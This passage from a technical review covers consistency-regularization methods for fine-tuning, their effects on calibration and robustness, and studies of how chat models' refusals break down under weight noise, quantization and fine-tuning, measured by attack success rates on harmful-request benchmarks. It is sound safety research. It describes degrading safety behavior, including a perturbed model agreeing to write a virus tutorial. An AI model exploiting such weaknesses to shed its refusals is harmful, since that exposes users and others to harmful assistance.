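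Liang and colleagues argue for comparing output probabilities instead of activations inside the network. The task loss depends on the probabilities, and softmax can turn equal distances between activations into very different changes in probability. Fraternal dropout, which uses squared distance before the softmax, scored only 35.04 in their translation test. But fraternal dropout differs from R-Drop in both the point of comparison and the distance measure, and Liang and colleagues ran it themselves in a setting they had tuned for R-Drop.

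### Penalties on noisy embeddings

Two years before R-Drop, researchers were already using consistency penalties to fine-tune pretrained language models. They disturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the bottom of the network. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, combined two penalties:

$$\lambda \max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}_S\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+z)\big) \;+\; \mu\, \mathrm{KL}_S\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\tilde\theta}(x)\big)$$

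KL_S is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The first term uses the small change z to the embeddings that alters the output most. The second compares the current model with a running average of its earlier weights, θ̃, so it penalizes changes in output caused by fine-tuning itself.

SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, from 84.5% to 85.6%. On RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 examples, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. Jiang and colleagues then removed each term in turn. On RTE, the comparison with earlier weights alone gave 70.8%, and the embedding term alone gave 71.2%. On MNLI, the embedding term produced most of the gain. The RTE result is interesting for safety because a penalty on the effects of weight updates brought nearly the full gain, although the experiment measured accuracy on the new task, not whether an old behavior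 survived.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the search for the worst z with a single random draw and dropped the second term. They calculate that this method, R3F, takes a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART takes at least twice as much. A variant, R4F, also limits how strongly the final classifier can amplify changes.

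"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" compared R3F with ordinary fine-tuning and with an improved version of it that trained longer and corrected a known flaw in the optimizer. On CoLA, which tests judgments of grammar, RoBERTa-large's best score in ten runs was 68.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.4 with the improved version and 71.2 with R3F. Nearly half of R3F's gain over ordinary fine-tuning could therefore be achieved without its consistency penalty. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the median R3F run scored 96.2%, below the improved version's median of 96.9%.

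It is also unclear how much the noise contributed. The noise had a scale of only 0.00001, and the model trained with 10% dropout at the same time. If the two passes used different dropout masks, the penalty mostly measured the effect of dropout, and R3F was nearly the same method as R-Drop.

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to the model retaining more of what it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned a model on SST-2 and then on three other tasks in sequence. After each stage, they froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on its activations to test how well it could still recognize sentiment. The classifier's scores fell over the sequence with ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with their method. However, they applied the penalty at every stage, so the result assumes a cooperative fine-tuner and doesn't show what happens when someone receives the model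 and trains it normally.

### Noise stability regularization

Noise stability regularization penalizes changes throughout the network. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, add Gaussian noise ε to the activations x entering layer b and compare every later layer with its undisturbed state:

$$R = \sum_{r=b}^{L} \lambda_r\, \big\| f^{b,r}(x+\varepsilon) - f^{b,r}(x) \big\|^2$$

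Here f^{b,r} is the part of the network from layer b to layer r, and L is the last layer. For small noise, the penalty mainly limits how steeply each layer's output changes with x. The idea came from observing that, in BERT-large, noise entering at a low layer quickly faded over the next few layers, but its effect became erratic higher up. More accurate fine-tuned models were usually less sensitive in those upper layers.

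Hua and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on four GLUE tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples each, using 25 random seeds. Adding the penalty raised the mean score from 70.13 to 73.31 on RTE, from 87.57 to 88.50 on MRPC (recognizing paraphrases), from 60.54 to 63.35 on CoLA and from 89.38 to 90.23 on STS-B (rating the similarity of sentences). Scores also varied less across seeds on all four tasks. On RTE, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.7% on the training data but rose on new data, as one would expect if the penalty reduced memorization.

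Training on noisy activations without the penalty raised RTE accuracy to 70.62%, only half a point above ordinary fine-tuning. Like R-Drop's control without the KL term, this result suggests that comparing the two passes matters more than the perturbation itself.

A later experiment by Hua, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), complicates that conclusion. They restricted the noise to directions that lead from a token's embedding toward its nearest neighbors. This noise alone raised RTE accuracy to 73.14%, and adding the penalty raised it to 74.33%. Most of the benefit therefore came from disturbing the model in relevant directions, which fits the mathematical analysis of fine-tuning.

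### Replications and stronger baselines

Several of these groups tested RTE, so their results can be compared directly:

| Penalty | Model | Tested by | Without penalty | With penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | BERT-base | Jiang and colleagues | 63.5 | 71.2 | 7.7 |
| R-Drop | BERT-base | Liang and colleagues | 68.2 | 71.1 | 2.9 |
| SMART | BERT-large | Hua and colleagues | 70.1 | 72.2 | 2.1 |
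| Noise stability | BERT-large | Hua and colleagues | 70.1 | 73.3 | 3.2 |
| SMART | RoBERTa-large | Jiang and colleagues | 86.6 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
| R-Drop | RoBERTa-large | Liang and colleagues | 86.6 | 88.4 | 1.8 |
| SMART | RoBERTa-large | Hua and colleagues | 81.0 | 82.4 | 1.4 |
| Noise stability | RoBERTa-large | Hua and colleagues | 81.0 | 81.5 | 0.5 |

On RTE, SMART and R-Drop brought BERT-base to almost the same accuracy from baselines nearly five points apart. Much of SMART's larger gain therefore reflects its weaker baseline. When Hua and colleagues reimplemented SMART, its gain on RoBERTa-large was about a quarter of the original. They reported the mean of 25 runs and trained for three epochs, whereas the original allowed up to six. RTE is also a coarse test because its development set has only 276 examples, so one more correct answer adds 0.36 points.

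The gains from noise stability mostly disappeared with RoBERTa-large, the better model. On CoLA, the gain fell from 2.8 points with BERT-large to 0.05 with RoBERTa-large. On SQuAD, a much larger question-answering dataset, the penalty raised RoBERTa-large's rate of exactly correct answers from 88.47% to 88.71%. A simpler method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values reached 88.86%, and the version of the penalty with restricted noise reached 88.93%.

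An independent test of R-Drop gave mixed results. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a system that labels private information in text and scores it by F1, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms. Adding R-Drop to an intermediate version of the training recipe raised F1 by 0.6 points on a test in seven languages. Adding it to a later version lowered F1 by 0.5 points on a test in twenty languages, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to −0.2, and the developers left it out. The recipe and the test both changed, so it's hard to say which caused the difference. The penalty may also have been too strong. The developers averaged the two task losses instead of adding them, so their coefficient of 1 is equivalent to an α of at least 2, twice the highest value that Liang and colleagues used on GLUE.

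R-Drop has another limitation at scale, since developers train many large language models without dropout. Without dropout, the two passes are identical and the penalty is always zero. These models need a different perturbation, such as added noise or a change to the weights.

### Learning from the Undesirable

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, use a weight change, and they test it on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each training step, their method attaches small LoRA matrices to a copy of the model and moves them one step in the direction that most increases the task loss:

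$$\theta_{\text{aux}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{aux}} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{aux}})}{\|\nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{aux}})\|}$$

Here α is the step size, not the weight of a penalty as in R-Drop. "Undesirable" means only that the changed copy does worse on the training task. The penalty is the average squared difference between the original model's activations and the copy's, over all layers and tokens. The original activations are a fixed target.

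The paper's headline result is a 16.8% relative improvement in math for Llama-3.1-8B. The introduction attributes this to training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but the tables show that it came from training on Alpagasus Dolly 3k, a general instruction dataset. The average score on three math tests was 37.9 before training, 37.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 43.2 with the penalty, which is 6.2 points, or 16.8%, higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, the average was 51.5 without the penalty and 54.2 with it, a relative gain of 5.2%.

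NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings and has no consistency penalty, scored 53.4 after GSM8K training. It achieved about 70% of the penalty's gain with much less compute. After training on the instruction dataset, it scored only 39.0, so the penalty had a clear advantage there. A training step with the penalty took three times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. A faster version, which shifts the activations directly instead of using LoRA, took 1.7 times as long and scored 53.2 in math.

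Nam and colleagues also tried other losses with the GSM8K data. Sharpness-aware training, a loss-robust method, scored 53.3. A KL penalty on the outputs scored 53.9, almost the same as the 54.2 for matching activations. So neither Liang and colleagues' case for matching outputs nor a case for matching activations seems to hold in general.

Differences this small may not be reliable. The math score was 51.5 with no penalty, 54.2 with a penalty weight λ of 5, and 48.1 with λ = 0.1. Such a weak penalty should hardly affect training, so the 3.4-point drop may come from variation between runs or an unreported difference in setup. Either could also produce the 2.7-point gain. However, after GSM8K training, the penalty beat ordinary fine-tuning in math on all four Llama and Mistral models and on Qwen3.

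The penalty also limited some side effects of fine-tuning. Before GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, scored 69.9 on two tests of truthfulness and recognition of hateful text. The score fell to 67.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.0 with the penalty. As with R3F, whoever fine-tunes the model has to apply the penalty.

### From accuracy to stability

Nam and colleagues tested stability more directly by asking GSM8K questions in five prompt formats, such as one that began with "Problem:" instead of "Question:". The standard deviation of accuracy across formats was 92.1% lower with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning, and average accuracy was higher. When they added noise to the embeddings, internal activations changed less with the penalty than with any other method they tested, including NEFTune, which trains on such noise. Both results suggest that robustness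 to one kind of disturbance can carry over to another.

However, a model can be equally accurate in two formats and still answer many questions differently. If it gets 60% of the questions right in each format, the two sets of correct answers may overlap on as few as 20% of the questions. The model would then be right in one format and wrong in the other on the other 80% of questions. Detecting this requires comparing the answers question by question.

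Accuracy also does not measure changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. A fall from 0.90 to 0.55 in the probability of the correct answer does not affect a multiple-choice score. If the correct answer is a refusal and the model samples its replies, the same fall raises the compliance rate from 10% to 45%.

Rare behaviors have little effect on an average score. If one test question in a thousand were a harmful request, a model that went from refusing all of them to refusing none would lose only 0.1 points, which is less than the standard deviation between random seeds on any of the four GLUE tasks that Hua and colleagues used.

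## Experiments on calibration and robustness

A consistency penalty may also affect a model's calibration and its robustness to disturbed inputs. Nearly all the experiments that measure either effect used image classifiers.

### Expected calibration error

ECE compares accuracy with average confidence within groups of similarly confident answers, where confidence is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer:

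$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into two groups:

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 51 | 85% | 10 points | 0.06 |
| 40 | 65% | 28 | 70% | 5 points | 0.02 |

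The ECE is 0.08. This model got 79 answers right, so a confidence of 79% on every answer would have given an ECE of zero, but would have been useless for deciding which answers to trust.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) separates a language model's overall level of confidence from its discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one constant before the softmax, can correct the level but generally can't repair the ranking. The starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 57.3% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 96.3%. Anything that makes a model this overconfident less confident lowers its ECE, even if its ranking gets no better.

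### Training dropout sub-models to agree

*Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout* (Lee, Park et al., 2022) trains the sub-models left by different dropout masks to agree. The method computes an image's features once, applies two masks just before the final layer, and penalizes the KL divergence between the two outputs in both directions. The task loss uses the features without dropout. Only the final layer runs more than once, so the method needs much less compute than R-Drop.

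On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalty lowered the ECE of a ResNet-18 from 0.120 to 0.075 and raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 77.0%. It also lowered ECE when Lee and colleagues added it to each of four other self-distillation methods, in one case from 0.067 to 0.034.

Some of the improvement may reflect the higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every group, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so 2.2 more points of accuracy would explain about half of the drop in ECE. The ECE comparison also lacks a network trained with ordinary dropout, which might have produced much of the calibration gain. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 53.8% without dropout, 64.6% with ordinary dropout and 66.6% with the penalty, so dropout alone produced most of the accuracy gain there.

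### Training sub-models to differ

Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, improved calibration by making sub-models less alike. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on after training. They ran each image through the network 30 times, with a random mask creating a sub-model each time, and averaged the outputs. Ordinary dropout removes single activations, but neighboring activations in an image network carry much the same information, so the sub-models are similar. Structured dropout makes them differ more by removing whole patches, channels or layers.

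The table shows their results on CIFAR-100. The last column measures how consistently five sub-models were right and wrong on the same images, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 74.6% | 0.157 | – |
| Ordinary dropout | 74.7% | 0.093 | 0.79 |
| Dropping patches | 75.4% | 0.055 | 0.71 |
| Dropping channels | 75.4% | 0.036 | 0.69 |
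| Dropping layers | 76.2% | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Five separately trained networks | 78.4% | 0.050 | 0.66 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the link with an identity from the theory of ensembles. For a yes/no question with correct answer y (1 or 0), let $h_t$ be the probability of "yes" from sub-model t and H the average over all T sub-models. Then

$$(y-H)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (y-h_t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (h_t-H)^2$$

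The error of the sub-models' average prediction equals their average individual error minus their diversity. Averaged over many questions, the error of the average prediction is also the sum of a squared version of the calibration error and a term that depends only on how well H separates the two answers. So if the individual error and the separation stay fixed, more diversity means better calibration.

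In practice, a higher dropout rate makes the sub-models more diverse but also less accurate. Agreement among models doesn't fully predict expected calibration error (ECE). The five separately trained networks disagreed most, yet dropping channels or layers gave a lower ECE. On photographs of house numbers, dropping layers produced both the highest agreement and the lowest ECE.

### When agreement helps and when it hurts

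The two results seem to conflict because a consistency penalty removes diversity. In fraternal dropout, the penalized variance is exactly the diversity term in the identity above. However, training for agreement can also lower the error of the individual sub-models.

Suppose one mask gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for a blurry photograph and another gives it 0.35. The average is 0.65 and the diversity is 0.09. If training moves both sub-models to 0.65, diversity falls to zero and the individual error falls by the same 0.09, so the average is as good as before. A single pass now also gives the more cautious answer. If training moves both to 0.95, the penalty is again zero, but the disagreement that signaled uncertainty is gone, and the model is confidently wrong if the photograph doesn't show a cat.

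How people run the network after training therefore matters. Lee and colleagues scored a single pass without dropout, where diversity among sub-models has no use. Zhang and colleagues scored an average of many passes with dropout, and found that a single sampled sub-model was very poorly calibrated with every kind of dropout they tested.

The outcome also depends on which prediction the sub-models agree on. The task loss makes them more confident on the training examples, for the reasons given in the mathematical analysis, while a strong consistency penalty can make them less confident. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, found that penalties based on KL divergence or squared distance often pushed predictions too close to uniform when the penalty weight was large. They preferred a cross-entropy penalty, which equals the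 KL penalty plus the entropy of the average prediction and so favors confident predictions. Moving predictions toward uniform improves ECE if the network is overconfident but worsens it if the network is underconfident.

Even if two passes agree on the right probability, say 0.65, we can't tell from it whether the photograph is ambiguous or the network has learned too little about such photographs. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) deals with the same problem in text classification. It trains single-pass student models to match language-model teachers that make several predictions per input. An ordinary student can reproduce only the average of the teacher's predictions, while a student that outputs a distribution over possible probabilities can also keep some of their spread. In most of the experiments, the second kind of student also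 had more balanced gains in calibration.

### Agreement as a confidence score

In *Consistency Calibration*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) measure a trained network's confidence by how often its predictions agree under perturbation, without changing the network. In the version they recommend, they add random noise to the raw scores 1,000 times and count how often each class scores highest. A class that scores highest 800 times gets a confidence of 80%. They choose the noise strength that gives the lowest ECE on a separate set of labeled images.

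For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.175 to 0.013, compared with 0.057 for temperature scaling. On ImageNet, it lowered ECE from 0.038 to 0.015.

The method works because softmax can give nearly the same confidence to predictions with very different gaps between their raw scores. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%, and a gap of 12 gives 99.999%. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3 is added to each score, the top class still has the highest score 88% of the time in the first case and 99.8% in the second. Tao and colleagues found that among predictions with over 99% confidence, the wrong ones had much smaller gaps, so noise flipped them more easily.

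Training a network to give consistent predictions under perturbation may remove the difference in how easily its right and wrong answers flip. Stronger noise restores the score if the penalty makes every prediction harder to flip by the same factor, but no noise level can separate wrong answers from right ones if the penalty makes them equally hard to flip. None of the six training losses in the main comparison includes a consistency penalty, but the results show that training can weaken the signal. With label smoothing, which trains a network toward a fixed confidence below 100%, the method lowered ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 0.078 to 0.051. It still worked well with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, lowering ECE from 0.045 to 0.014.

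*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2025) applies a similar method to language models. It shifts the activations behind each token of an answer in the direction that makes the token less likely. A small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, then turns the change in the output into a confidence score. Across four chat models, the ECE of this score was between 0.042 and 0.087. Answers that took a larger shift to change were more likely to be correct. The chat models were kept frozen, so these results don't show whether stability would still predict correctness after consistency training.

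A model can also agree with itself often and still make many errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed sets of 50 sampled answers to difficult science questions from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. The largest model agreed with itself 89% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the mini version. However, its majority answer was right slightly less often, at 48% against 52%. Even when at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. Ding did not identify the cause, and random sampling is a different disturbance from dropout or noise. Even so, a developer who uses agreement as a warning signal should check after any consistency training that agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones.

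### Corrupted and adversarial inputs

Lee and colleagues also tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that changes every pixel by one step in the direction that increases the loss.

| Photographs | Clean accuracy, without → with penalty | Accuracy under attack, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% → 77.0% | 37.9% → 47.1% |
| Birds | 53.8% → 66.6% | 17.0% → 24.8% |
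| Dogs | 63.8% → 69.9% | 19.2% → 22.6% |

Accuracy under attack rose on all three datasets. But on the bird and dog datasets, the attack lowered accuracy by more points with the penalty than without it, because clean accuracy had risen more than accuracy under attack. Lee and colleagues compare the effect to that of adversarial training, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from a test with a one-step attack. Walter and colleagues kept a network's loss steady for longer under a weak attack just by scaling up its last layer.

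Mean accuracy over 15 kinds of image corruption rose from 47.5% to 48.3%, a smaller gain than on clean images. The penalty raised accuracy on fog, low contrast and most kinds of blur, but lowered it on all three kinds of random pixel noise, so agreement under dropout near the output did not make the model more robust to noise at the input.

Jeong and Shin's penalty targets input noise directly, and they measured it with a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size. They used randomized smoothing in its original form, where a classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no change to the image shorter than

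$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the result. With σ = 0.25, a vote share of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.32, and 99% guarantees 0.58. A penalty on disagreement among the noisy copies raises p and therefore extends the guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, the penalty raised the average certified radius at σ = 0.25 from 0.424 to 0.551, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 75.9%. The share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of 0.75 rose from 25% to 47%. An older method, which compares a noisy image with the clean one but applies the task loss only to the clean one, reached an average radius of just 0.421. Jeong and Shin applied the task loss to the noisy images too, so both terms trained the network on noisy images like those it would classify in the final majority vote.

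The penalty made individual predictions less confident but more alike, so robustness here did not depend on extreme confidence. The results still depended heavily on the penalty's weight. At σ = 0.5, raising the weight from 10 to 20 added only 0.012 to the average radius and lowered accuracy by almost six points. In a test on handwritten digits, networks with a very large weight often reached the maximum radius for every input while their accuracy fell to chance.

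### Why input robustness does not imply weight robustness

These robustness tests changed only the images, so the results may not extend to changes in the weights. In a one-layer model, for example, the score is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. For the input (1, 1), the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both give a score of 2. Noise of size s on each input shifts the score by about 2s with the first set of weights and 1.4s with the second, so spreading out the weights makes the model more robust to input noise. Noise of size s on each weight shifts the score by about 1.4s in both cases, because its effect depends only on the input.

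Training a deep network also changes the activations each layer receives, so input robustness and weight robustness may improve together, but experiments are needed to test this.

### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the calibration of a language model trained with a consistency penalty under dropout or weight noise. The closest studies either train models to agree across prompts or measure calibration after a different kind of training. For example, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) penalizes differences between a model's answers to reworded prompts. It reports average gains of 11.6% in agreement and 8.9% in F1, but neither metric measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

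Agreement alone can't ensure calibration. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models toward self-consistency, notes that a calibration objective needs an outside source of correct answers because a model can't compute on its own whether it was right.

The choice of starting model can also make calibration results easy to misread. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), language models are usually well calibrated after pretraining, but chat training makes their calibration much worse. A penalty that merely flattened a chat model's probabilities could therefore lower its expected calibration error (ECE). A useful study would report discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, as well as ECE, and would include a control with ordinary dropout.

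When Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers for five rounds, accuracy hardly changed, but the model became more overconfident. Accuracy on the 20% of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Most of the increase in confidence came from training on each sampled answer twice, and the rest from a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens. In a single run without either, the model's entropy on its own answers stayed flat. A penalty that compares whole distributions avoids this particular problem because it doesn't treat one sampled answer as the only correct one.

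Evidence for the benefits of diversity in language models is mixed. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers to varied paraphrases of a question improved calibration without lowering accuracy, and that sampling from a new paraphrase was more informative than sampling again from the same one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), where models judged whether two records describe the same thing, Monte Carlo dropout often lowered ECE, but the difference was almost never statistically significant.

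*Just how sure are you?* (2026) provides the most relevant result for preserving behavior. It trains models to state their confidence when answering questions about medical images, and uses a KL penalty to keep the answers close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Without the penalty, accuracy fell by 15.0 points on one unfamiliar test and 11.3 on another, and about 22% of outputs no longer stated confidence in the required format. The penalty thus protected the model's existing abilities during confidence training, but not against later changes to the finished model.

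## Measurements of safety behavior under noise, quantization and fine-tuning

Whether refusals need a consistency penalty depends on how easily they break without one. Several groups have disturbed finished chat models that were not trained to resist the disturbance, and counted how often the models still refused.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and measured the attack success rate (ASR) along the way. For each layer i, they drew a random Gaussian direction $d_i$ and rescaled it to the length of that layer's weights $\theta_i$:

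$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|, \qquad \theta(\alpha) = \theta + \alpha\,\hat d$$

With α = 0.1, the noise in every layer is about a tenth as large as the weights. Scaling the noise to the weights avoids the problem from the mathematical analysis, where noise of a fixed size disturbs unbalanced networks more. Peng and colleagues varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step, they gave the model the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

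All four models kept refusing while α was small, then abruptly stopped as it grew. Peng and colleagues call the range where the models kept refusing the safety basin. The basin also appeared with a second set of prompts and with a safety model as the judge, and it was wider for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B.

The models always produced the most likely token, which may explain part of this shape. Choosing tokens this way hides changes in probability, as a multiple-choice score does. If noise gradually makes a refusal less likely, the ASR stays flat until compliance becomes the more likely opening, and then it jumps. A consistency penalty would detect the decline inside the basin, while the ASR is still flat.

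To compare models, Peng and colleagues average the safety margin over the disturbed versions:

$$\mathrm{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - \mathrm{ASR}(\alpha)\big], \qquad \mathrm{ASR}(\alpha) < 100$$

The score is the mean over three random directions, and higher is safer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 90.4 (with Llama 2's system prompt, since it has none of its own), Llama-2-7B-chat 85.3, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 82.0. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored lowest, at 77.4 in one table and 73.3 in another. Without perturbation, the four models had almost the same attack success rates, between 0.2% and 2.5%, so the score shows differences that an ordinary safety test misses.

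VISAGE gives little information about the width of the basin, however, because the condition on the right excludes every point where the ASR is 100%. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 in both directions and nothing beyond scores 100, and so does a model whose cutoff is α = 0.4. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately.

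The system prompt also affects the VISAGE score more than most differences between models do. Removing it lowered the score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 20.8, so the score describes a model together with its prompt.

### Noise and rounding in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Before applying their zeroth-order refinement, Liu and colleagues perturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got less reassuring results. They measured general ability by perplexity and by general accuracy, which is the average over 11 standard tests. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and a value of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The last three columns give the attack success rate (ASR) by judge.

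| Disturbance | Perplexity | General accuracy | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| W4A16 | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| W4A4 | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, weakest | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, medium | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, strongest | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
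| Activation noise, strongest | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The ASR rose under every disturbance. The rates are multiples of 1/300 or 1/600, which suggests about 300 prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between two HarmBench rates has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the runs are treated as independent. The 10-point rise at W4A16 is much larger than that, but the 4-point rise under the weakest weight noise could be sampling error.

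These numbers are compatible with a safety basin. On Peng and colleagues' 80 prompts, a 4-point rise is about three extra replies, which would look flat in a plot that runs from 0% to 100%. HarmBench also probably contains more requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct only just refuses, since the model already complies with a tenth of HarmBench but refuses nearly all of AdvBench. A small disturbance can make the model comply with those borderline requests without changing its response to the clear cases.

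The type of disturbance also matters. W4A4 quantization and the medium level of weight noise both raise perplexity to 13.9, but the HarmBench ASR is 25.7% with W4A4 and 15.7% with the noise. Peng and colleagues found the basin in all four models by moving along random directions, and rounding errors are not random in the same way.

### Does safety fail first?

At W4A16, the ASR doubles while perplexity rises by 9%. These percentages have different starting points, so they don't by themselves show that safety is far more fragile than general ability. A low ASR can double after only a few lost refusals, and general accuracy can't fall much below the level of guessing.

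Liu and colleagues' results for a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, give a rough estimate of that level. W4A4 destroyed this model, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232, and it still scored 31.3% on the 11 tests. Taking 31.3% as the floor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct too, we can compare the share of ability lost with the share of refusals lost:

| Disturbance | Ability above the floor lost | Refusals lost, by judge |
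|---|---|---|
| W4A16 | 7% | 11–12% |
| W4A4 | 32% | 17–32% |
| Weight noise, weakest | 8% | 3–4% |
| Weight noise, strongest | 22% | 7–17% |

On this scale, safety fell faster than general ability only at W4A16, while under weight noise general ability fell more. The W4A16 result did not carry over to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, whose HarmBench attack success rate fell from 29.7% to 27.7%. Liu and colleagues' data therefore do not support a general rule that safety degrades faster than ability.

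Peng and colleagues also give examples in which perturbation affected refusal and capability differently. At α = −0.25 along one random direction, Llama-2-7B-chat solved a simple arithmetic problem and agreed to write a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but called the arithmetic problem unclear. At ±0.5, it produced gibberish. On three subjects from MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, its scores changed gradually, while its refusals changed abruptly. Its abstract algebra score peaked at α = 0.2 rather than at 0.

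*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) offers the best evidence that quantization can make a model less safe without noticeably reducing text quality. The study covers 51 combinations of six models and various number formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to limit the damage from 4-bit rounding. With GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5.

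That rise casts some doubt on the quality measure, which compares a reply with a reference text. Rounding a small model to 4 bits is unlikely to make it so much better, and the score may have risen because the replies changed in style or length. A collapse in refusals while accuracy on hard questions held steady would be more convincing. Still, a developer who checked only this score would have approved the model.

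Kadadekar also reports that each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with six models and no relationship between quality and safety, all six signs would agree in only about 3% of pairs. The result shows that quality doesn't reliably predict safety, but not that the two move in opposite directions in any particular model.

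### What the judges count

The judges' results differ most when the model is badly damaged. W4A4 quantization broke Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which then produced neither refusals nor useful instructions. Its ASR was 0% according to the HarmBench classifier, 72% according to Llama Guard 3, and 100% according to the search for refusal phrases, which counts any response without such a phrase as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful.

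When Liu and colleagues raised the activation noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to its highest level, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 37% to 63% according to Llama Guard but fell from 26% to 23% according to HarmBench. The model was probably becoming both less likely to refuse harmful requests and less able to carry them out. Anyone testing a consistency penalty under strong noise has to decide which of these changes matters, because the penalty could look useful according to one judge and useless according to the other.

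Fluency also doesn't show that a reply is harmful. Llama-2-7B-chat's perplexity stayed low up to about α = 0.4, so Peng and colleagues conclude that the high ASR outside the basin is not just due to gibberish. But the virus tutorial at α = −0.25 began by advising the reader to identify the needs of the person they wanted to help. The phrase search counts this reply as a success, although its opening would not help an attacker.

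### Why quantization studies disagree

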